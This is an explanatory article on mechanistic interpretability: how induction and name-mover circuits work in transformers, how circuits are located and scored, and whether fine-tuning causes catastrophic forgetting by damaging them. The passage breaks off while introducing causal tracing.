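# Transformer circuits and catastrophic forgetting: does fine-tuning break the circuits behind earlier abilities?

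## Transformers, circuits and catastrophic forgetting

A transformer is the type of neural network used in most current language models, which continue a text by predicting its next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Fine-tuning often makes the model better at the new material but worse at something it could do before. When the decline is large, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

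A separate field, mechanistic interpretability, studies how a trained model arrives at its output. Its researchers have traced some abilities of language models to circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a task together. One hypothesis is that catastrophic forgetting happens because fine-tuning damages the circuits behind a model's earlier abilities.

### From a sentence to a prediction

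The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on 100,000 sentences of this kind. The model ranked the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of them.

The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token it looks up a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the token and its position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later component adds its output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each layer contains 12 attention heads and one feedforward layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of layer $\ell$ on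 the residual stream $h$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything the heads and feedforward layers have added on the way. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and information that one component writes into it stays there until another component removes it. This additive structure is what makes it possible to ask how much a single head contributes to a prediction.

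Attention heads move information between positions. The last token in the example is "to", and its starting vector contains nothing about Mary, so some head has to bring that information over. Each head has four weight matrices. It multiplies the residual stream at every position by the first three, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the key at each position up to that point:

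$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by the fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

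Elhage and colleagues showed that the four matrices do two separable jobs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, or QK, determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, or OV, determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. A head that ought to copy "Mary" can therefore fail by attending to "John", or by attending to "Mary" and writing something else. The separation also limits what one head can do. In the one-layer models they studied, a head that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also had to raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because what the head wrote after attending to "keep" did not depend on whether the current token was "in" or "at".

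The feedforward layer, also called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, typically numbering four times the residual stream's dimension. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately (a common choice sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original size.

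After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For the sentences about two names, Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. The average probability of the correct name was only 49% because the sentence can continue in many ways that involve neither person, so the logit difference is a better measure of this ability.

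Some predictions don't need attention heads or feedforward layers. A token's starting vector also reaches the unembedding matrix directly, and that path alone can encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But this path can only use the current token, so to pick "Mary" after "to", the model needs its heads and feedforward layers to work together.

### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the fact that a word is a name. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of possible values of a vector inside the model, so the vector's dot product with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the direction (or other geometric structure) must both predict the property and be causally relevant, so that intervening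 on it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They add that even when a direction passes this test, the model may also represent the property elsewhere. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions.

Researchers define a circuit by drawing the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and feedforward layers, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the two-names task, which made up 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position.

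A circuit includes both nodes, which are model components, and the edges between them. In a transformer, the strength of an edge depends on the product of two matrices, one that the earlier component uses to write to the residual stream and one that the later component uses to read from it. The edge has no separate weight. A later head can use an earlier head's output to form its query, key or value. When the output helps form the query or key, it influences where the later head attends, as in the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Changing either component can break the connection even if the other stays the same.

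Researchers disagree about how natural these units are. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single heads, like single neurons, often serve several functions, and that some representations may spread over several layers. A change in a head that belongs to one task's circuit may therefore have nothing to do with that task.

### How researchers find a circuit

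The oldest test is ablation, which removes a component's output to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest form replaces the output with zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. These sentences had the same grammar as the test sentences but three unrelated names, so no name was a natural answer. The average still showed that a name stood at a certain position, but it removed the information needed to choose between names.

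Activation patching replaces the component's activation with one from another run. A researcher runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John and on a version with other names, copies one head's output from the second run into the first, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The change in the logit difference measures that head's causal effect. Path patching replaces the activation only along chosen edges. Wang and colleagues used it to work backward from the output, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the logits, then for heads that influenced those heads, and so on.

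This is slow with thousands of edges, so several groups have automated it. ACDC goes through the graph from output to input, patches each edge and discards those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge. However, the estimate is a linear approximation and can miss interactions between components.

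Learned masks turn the search for a circuit into an optimisation problem. Each component or edge gets a switch, and gradient descent (which also trains the model) finds a small set of switches that accounts for the behaviour. This can find components that matter only in combination, which patching one component at a time can miss. But the result depends partly on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate.

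All these methods examine a single model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching, which compares a model with its fine-tuned version. The researcher runs both models on the same text, rather than one model on two inputs as in ordinary patching, and replaces the output of a head in the original model with the output of the same head in the fine-tuned one. If the original model then performs like the fine-tuned one, that head's output contains the relevant difference.

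A head's output depends on its input as well as its weights, so the difference may have arisen in an earlier layer. The method also assumes that both models encode information in compatible ways. Prakash and colleagues noted that fine-tuning could have moved the information into different directions, in which case a patch might fail even though both models had the information.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

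Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone, with everything outside it ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}$$

$F$ is a performance measure, $C$ is the circuit and $M$ is the full model. If the full model has an average logit difference of 4.0 on a task and the circuit alone has 3.4, the faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0, or 85%. For the two-names circuit, Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.56 for the full model and a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit, which gives a faithfulness of 87%.

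The faithfulness score depends on several choices. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) uses a version that first subtracts the score of the empty circuit, with every component ablated, from both the top and bottom of the fraction. If the empty circuit in the example scored 1.0, the faithfulness would fall from 85% to 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. The score also depends on the circuit's size, so the benchmark *MIB* (2025) measures faithfulness at several sizes and computes the area under the resulting curve. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes in the method often change the scores significantly. Comparing a circuit before and after fine-tuning is therefore only meaningful if researchers ablate in the same way both times.

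Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's score the circuit reproduces, so it can stay high even when the model gets worse at the task. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the full model's logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0 and the circuit's from 3.4 to 0.85. Faithfulness is 85% both before and after, although the model has lost most of the ability. Studies of forgetting therefore need the two raw scores as well as the ratio.

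A faithful circuit can also leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. Each circuit is perfectly faithful without the other. Completeness is the criterion that catches this. It requires that the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the removal of any set $K$ of the circuit's components, so that

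$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K$. If $K$ is the whole of the first circuit, nothing remains of $C$, while the full model still performs the task with the second one.

There are too many possible sets to try them all. In the two-names circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst case found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The circuit was faithful but not complete. In studies of forgetting, damage to a known circuit may therefore not remove an ability if the model has a second way of producing it.

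Minimality, conversely, requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Formally, each component must have some set $K$ of other components such that, once $K is removed, removing the component as well clearly changes the circuit's performance. Prakash and colleagues used a 1% threshold of this kind to reduce a circuit in Llama-7B, a larger language model, from 90 attention heads to 72. In practice, few circuits do well on every criterion. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

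### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues to train all of the model's weights. At each step, it computes how the error on the new data would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed. For each selected weight matrix, it trains two much smaller matrices and adds their product to the original. This requires far less memory and restricts the change in each weight matrix to a limited number of directions.

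The data and the goal vary too. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests and suitable responses. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that meet some standard, such as a correct solution to a problem. Continued pretraining trains the model on a large amount of text from one domain, such as code. Unless the developer mixes in older data or penalizes changes to the model, none of these procedures trains the model to keep an ability that the new data do not exercise.

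### Catastrophic forgetting and its measurement

Catastrophic forgetting was known before the transformer existed. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) fine-tuned language models on sentences with the invented verb "blorked". It names catastrophic forgetting as a potential concern when training on such a small dataset, citing McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and French (1999). It uses the common definition, in which fine-tuning substantially harms the knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining.

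Most studies measure the harm with a benchmark unrelated to the new data. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), for example, describes testing models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, before and after fine-tuning on industrial technical reports. The choice of benchmark affects the result. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used five sets of common-sense and science questions to test models fine-tuned on mathematics, and excluded two other sets because scores on them had gone up. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing how much forgetting different training methods cause, but it would overstate the damage if the aim were to find out whether fine-tuning makes a model worse overall.

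An average can hide a good deal of forgetting even on a single benchmark. If a model forgets 100 answers and learns 100 others, its score stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count forgetting question by question, as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. They also correct for luck. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting by this count, although neither had any knowledge to lose. The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the $k$ options, and it subtracts

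$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}),$$

where $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after. Take a test with four options on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, with no new correct answers. The first factor is 0.20 / 3, or about 6.7%, which is the share of questions the model originally got right by luck. Multiplied by 0.30, this gives 2%, and the corrected forgetting is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for the same example, which does not follow from their formula.) The correction does not remove every source of noise. The researchers had the models choose their words partly at random, as is common, so some answers may have changed for that reason alone.

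Estimates of the loss in practice differ widely. Harmon and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues (2025), who found that continual fine-tuning lowered performance on MMLU by about 10% and that forgetting got worse as models got larger. Harmon and colleagues' own study tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks, and they describe most of the forgetting as low to moderate. Instruction tuning did the most harm to knowledge of facts and culture. Larger models tended to forget less, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues reported. Harmon and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier work to differences between academic set-ups and the way developers train their models. If they are right, severe forgetting results from some kinds of fine-tuning but is not inevitable.

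Automatic scoring can also miss a model's answer, which no correction for guessing can fix. Harmon and colleagues read the answers of models specialised in code and found that such a model might respond to a question about the US president and then continue with lines of code, sometimes with the answer embedded in them, where the scoring had trouble extracting it. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. They therefore warn that their measure may record a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has.

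When a model loses an ability after fine-tuning, a benchmark shows only that the model no longer gives the right answers. If the ability has a known circuit, researchers can also examine the components that used to produce those answers and ask whether the circuit has been broken.

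## Circuits found in attention heads

To tell whether fine-tuning has broken a circuit, researchers need to know how it worked before. They have described two circuits, both made up mostly of attention heads, in particular detail. One continues repeated sequences, and the other chooses between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John.

### Induction

After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, "Dursley" is a good guess the next time "Mrs" appears. Transformers can make such guesses with an induction circuit, which completes the pattern A B … A with B. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training, because it only uses what followed A earlier in the same text.

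An induction circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. If the text contains "Mrs Dursley", the residual stream at "Dursley" then also contains the information that "Mrs" came before. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head in the later layer forms a query at that position and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. The key at "Dursley" matches best because it reflects the preceding "Mrs", so the induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises that token's logit.

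This kind of connection is called K-composition, because the earlier head's output helps form the later head's keys. Let $x_i$ be the starting vector of the token at position $i$, and let the superscript $p$ mark the matrices of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the previous position, it adds $W_O^p W_V^p x_{j-1}$ to the stream at position $j$. Leaving out scaling and all other heads, the induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

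$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \;+\; x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^p W_V^p\, x_{j-1}.$$

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at $j$, and the right-hand term compares it with the token before $j$. In an induction head, the right-hand term dominates, and it is largest when the current token is the same as the token before $j$. A model with one attention layer has only the left-hand term. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but not in models with one.

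They measured the strength of the connection from the weights alone, as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^p \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F \,\lVert W_{OV}^p \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. From this they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they analysed, one first-layer head had strong K-composition with several second-layer heads, and these turned out to be the induction heads. (A bug in their code affected the original figure, which they later corrected.) Researchers could compute the same quantity before and after fine-tuning to see whether the connection between two heads has weakened.

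Elhage and colleagues then ran the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together does not help on such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier repetition. The heads' weights also fit the explanation that they match and copy tokens. Both operations require mapping a token to itself, which a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues tends to do. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both operations.

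Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one to find the token that came next. The earlier head's output therefore helps form the induction head's query instead of its key. A researcher who measured only K-composition in such a model could wrongly conclude that it had no working induction circuit.

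### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

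They followed both measures through the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the correct token's probability was then typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had occurred before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

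Two changes can coincide because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the proportion $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. A head with shifted keys no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning as well, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

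Their strongest evidence came from ablation. When they removed induction heads from small models without feedforward layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Ablation also reduced it in small models with feedforward layers, but the heads' contribution is harder to determine there because in-context learning could partly depend on interactions between attention and feedforward layers.

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so the match in timing is less precise. Another explanation is that the models learned around that time to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that small models are too small to learn. The researchers did find heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the tests for induction and also performed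 more abstract tasks. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Such examples make a broad role for induction heads plausible but do not establish that most in-context learning in large models depends on them. Damaged induction heads are therefore only one possible cause if a large model gets worse at using the examples in its prompt after fine-tuning.

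Copying also cannot explain how a model gives an answer that does not appear in the text. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and had to work out which task it was in order to label a new item. Accuracy rose in three steps, each with a different circuit. The first circuit ignored the examples and reached 30–40%, about the accuracy of guessing among the three tasks. The second used the examples' labels but not their items and reached about 75%. The third joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and reached 100%.

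With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A model's score can therefore change gradually while one circuit abruptly replaces another. The experiment tested only how models first learn a task, not whether forgetting follows the same pattern.

### How induction heads form, and how many a model needs

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how the induction circuit forms, partly because in-context learning can fade again with longer training. They trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward layers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters with random labels, then a new image of one of the two. The model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

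To separate the parts of the circuit, they fixed some of the model's activations at ideal values from the start of training and measured how quickly the model learned the rest. The sudden improvement appeared to depend on three operations: copying information from the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Each is of little use without the others, so the loss stays flat until all three have begun to form, then falls quickly. The model learned the matching step more slowly when there were more kinds of characters, and the label-copying step more slowly when there were more possible labels.

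In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result mathematically, using a simplified transformer whose weights all start at zero. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Experiments showed that three of these are enough to form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the query attend to the right label, and the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers let only these three parameters change, the circuit still formed, slightly faster than before. They also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

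If the circuit is a chain of this kind, a single failed operation stops it even if the other two remain intact. But a model may have several such chains. The network of Singh and colleagues had eight heads in its second layer, many of which became strong induction heads. It got 99.99% of the answers right with all eight heads, and about 98% with either the strongest head alone or the other seven without it. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. The previous-token heads were also redundant, and one induction head could draw on several of them.

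Ablating one head at a time would have made most of these heads appear to do nothing. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested each head with all the others in its layer switched off, to measure how much it could do alone. The same precaution applies to fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning could disable the strongest induction head and leave accuracy almost unchanged, and a head whose removal has no effect may still work well.

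### Indirect object identification

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the indirect object, in this case "Rebecca". In rough terms, the circuit's heads list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

The repetition becomes detectable at the second "Mark". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "Mark" and write information about its position. Induction heads provide the same information by a second route. A previous-token head records at "and" that "Mark" came before it, and the induction heads then attend from the second "Mark" to "and". This would normally make "and" a more likely next word, but here later heads use the output as a pointer to the first "Mark".

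The model makes its prediction at the final word, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, "Mark") attend from "to" to the second "Mark" and copy the information that the name is repeated. Their output enters the queries of three name mover heads and makes them attend less to "Mark". The name movers attend mainly to "Rebecca" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues checked these roles separately. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the repeated name. To test copying, they passed names through each name mover's OV matrices. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

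The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that pointed to the wrong position reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The name movers therefore depend on earlier heads encoding positions in a form that later heads can use. Fine-tuning could disrupt this encoding without changing the name movers' own weights.

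Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Fine-tuning could weaken the ability without damaging the heads that produce it if it increased the negative name movers' output, which could then cancel more of what the name movers contribute.

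The description also predicts that the model should make mistakes when both names occur twice, because repetition no longer distinguishes them. Inserting the sentence "Rebecca had a good day" before the second clause creates this situation. On sentences altered this way, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors.

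Wang and colleagues left all the feedforward layers running when they measured the circuit's faithfulness at 87%, so the heads did not achieve that figure alone. Removing any single feedforward layer after the first left performance good, but removing all of the layers after the first destroyed the ability. Damage outside the 26 heads could therefore also stop the model from choosing the right name. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads was about as faithful, although the full model also uses the negative heads.

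### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had begun to contribute directly to the right answer, and they named the eight most influential of these backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like weaker name movers. The other four had behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

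This kind of compensation is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that can work without them. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause. The redundant induction heads of Singh and colleagues also arose without dropout.

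In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removal of the name movers to two heads called the negative name movers. These heads suppress a name that the model is already about to predict, and much of that prediction comes from the name movers. When the name movers are removed, the two heads attend less to the name and suppress it less, which partly offsets the loss. This part of the compensation comes from weaker suppression, not from a second copy of the ability.

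Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single heads in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens of its training data. It compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the head was removed. If the head contributes 2.0 but the logit falls by only 0.5, other components have made up for 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and usually left a small, noticeable loss.

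GPT-2 small kept 95% of its logit difference without any of its name movers, so an ability that remains intact after fine-tuning does not prove that its circuit is intact. If ablating a head in a fine-tuned model has little effect, other components may be compensating, so researchers should also measure the head's direct contribution.

Ablation is an imperfect guide to the effects of fine-tuning because it removes one set of heads and leaves every other weight unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change the name movers and their backups together. If the ability disappears after fine-tuning, either the backups have failed too or something has overridden them. To explain the loss, a researcher would have to examine both sets of heads and the components that suppress their output.

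### How the ablation method changes the verdict

How researchers measure faithfulness also affects whether a circuit appears broken. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices in this measurement, including whether to ablate heads or the connections between them, which values to put in their place, and at which token positions. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

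Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Leaving a head active also leaves all its outgoing connections active, including those outside the circuit. Ablating individual connections is a stricter test of the proposed circuit.

The replacement values also matter. The averages that Wang and colleagues used blur which name stood at a position, while an output from a single other sentence puts a different name there. Switching between the two can change a circuit's score even if the model stays the same. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing activations with zero and replacing them with values from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

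The result also depends on the direction of the test. A researcher can run the model on the correct sentence and disrupt everything outside the circuit, which forces the relevant information to pass through the circuit. Or the researcher can run the model on an altered sentence and restore only the circuit's activations. Information from the correct sentence can then also flow from the restored components through connections outside the circuit, so the circuit may appear more capable than it is.

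*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform, so a claim about a circuit should specify the ablation. The paper does not recommend one method for all purposes. A claim that fine-tuning has broken a circuit should also specify the ablation.

A researcher who uses mean ablation to test a circuit before and after fine-tuning must decide whether to recompute the averages for the fine-tuned model. Averages from the original model may be unusual values for the fine-tuned one, and the circuit could score badly for that reason alone. Recomputing them avoids this problem, but then the two tests insert different values. The result is more convincing if the circuit appears broken with both sets of averages.

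### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Several circuits may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained feedforward networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network reproduced its behaviour without error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations of what its neurons computed, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests.

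Such networks are very different from language models, and a function with two binary inputs gives a test few chances to distinguish between circuits. But there is also evidence of alternative circuits in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternatives in real models were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

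Circuits also vary with the examples used to find them. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper cites a 2025 study in which an automated method for transformers found markedly different circuits after researchers only paraphrased the prompts. It proposes a method with stability guarantees.

It is less clear whether these circuits differ in what they do. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a study that changed the statistics of the inputs but kept the task the same, and found circuits with different components that carried out the same computation. The study called this pattern "phantom specialisation". On this view, much of the disagreement between circuits is superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* itself varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits could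 not stand in for one another. Both results may hold for their own tasks and methods, so researchers cannot assume in advance that two circuits found for one behaviour are equivalent.

This is a serious problem for studying forgetting by searching for the circuit before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two lists of components, because the lists could differ even if the model had not changed. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as the difference between two searches on the original model with paraphrased prompts. Only a difference clearly larger than that baseline is evidence of a change. The baseline matters most when a model's confidence in its answers has dropped, since alternative circuits seem to be most common then.

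Researchers can identify a circuit in the original model, then test the same components in the fine-tuned model. If those components no longer perform their original function, the circuit has changed. That change explains a lost ability only if no other circuit could produce the ability.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique to be useful. Researchers could instead require that it correctly predict the effects of interventions on the model. For a lost ability, they could use cross-model patching to put the original outputs of the supposedly broken heads back into the fine-tuned model. If the ability returns, changes in those outputs contributed to the loss, even if other circuits could also have done the task. If it does not, the cause may lie in components the circuit leaves out, or the later layers may no longer use the restored outputs as they did.

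## What feedforward layers do in circuits

The two-names task depends on feedforward layers as well as attention heads. Feedforward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so most of the weights that full fine-tuning can change lie outside the attention heads.

### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in a feedforward layer works like an entry in a memory. The neuron's input weights, one row of $W_1$, are its key $k_i$. Its output weights, one column of $W_2$, are its value $v_i$. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention heads.) The layer's output is then a weighted sum of values:

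$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot h + b_i)\, v_i + b_2.$$

The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the value is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when active. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and contains $h = (2, 1, 0)$, the layer has two neurons and no biases, and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero:

| Neuron | Key | Value | $k_i \cdot h$ | After $\sigma$ | Contribution |
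|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 6) |
| 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The layer adds (0, 0, 6), and the stream becomes (2, 1, 6). If fine-tuning changed the first key to (−1, 1, 0), the dot product would be −1 and the neuron would stay inactive, although its value would be intact. If fine-tuning changed the value instead, the neuron would respond to the same inputs but add a different vector to the stream. These two failures are similar to an attention head attending to the wrong token or copying the wrong information.

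To see what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 pieces of text that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Lower layers mostly responded to wording and upper layers more to meaning. The students saw only the texts that activated each neuron most, so weaker activations may follow other patterns.

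Multiplying a neuron's value by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the value makes more likely. For one neuron in layer 15, the top token was "part", and 92% of the 50 texts that most strongly activated the neuron continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". Such close matches are rare, but they are not due to chance. In the upper layers, the value's top token matched the next word of the neuron's strongest example at most 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing. In the lower ten layers, it almost never matched.

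A feedforward layer's contribution usually comes from many neurons together. A typical text activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron's value vector.

### How a model recalls a fact

Language models can complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", although the sentence does not mention the city. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where this information enters the computation. It uses three runs:

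- In the clean run, the model processes the normal sentence, and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject ("The Space Needle"), which usually makes the model give a wrong answer.
- In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one activation from the clean run.

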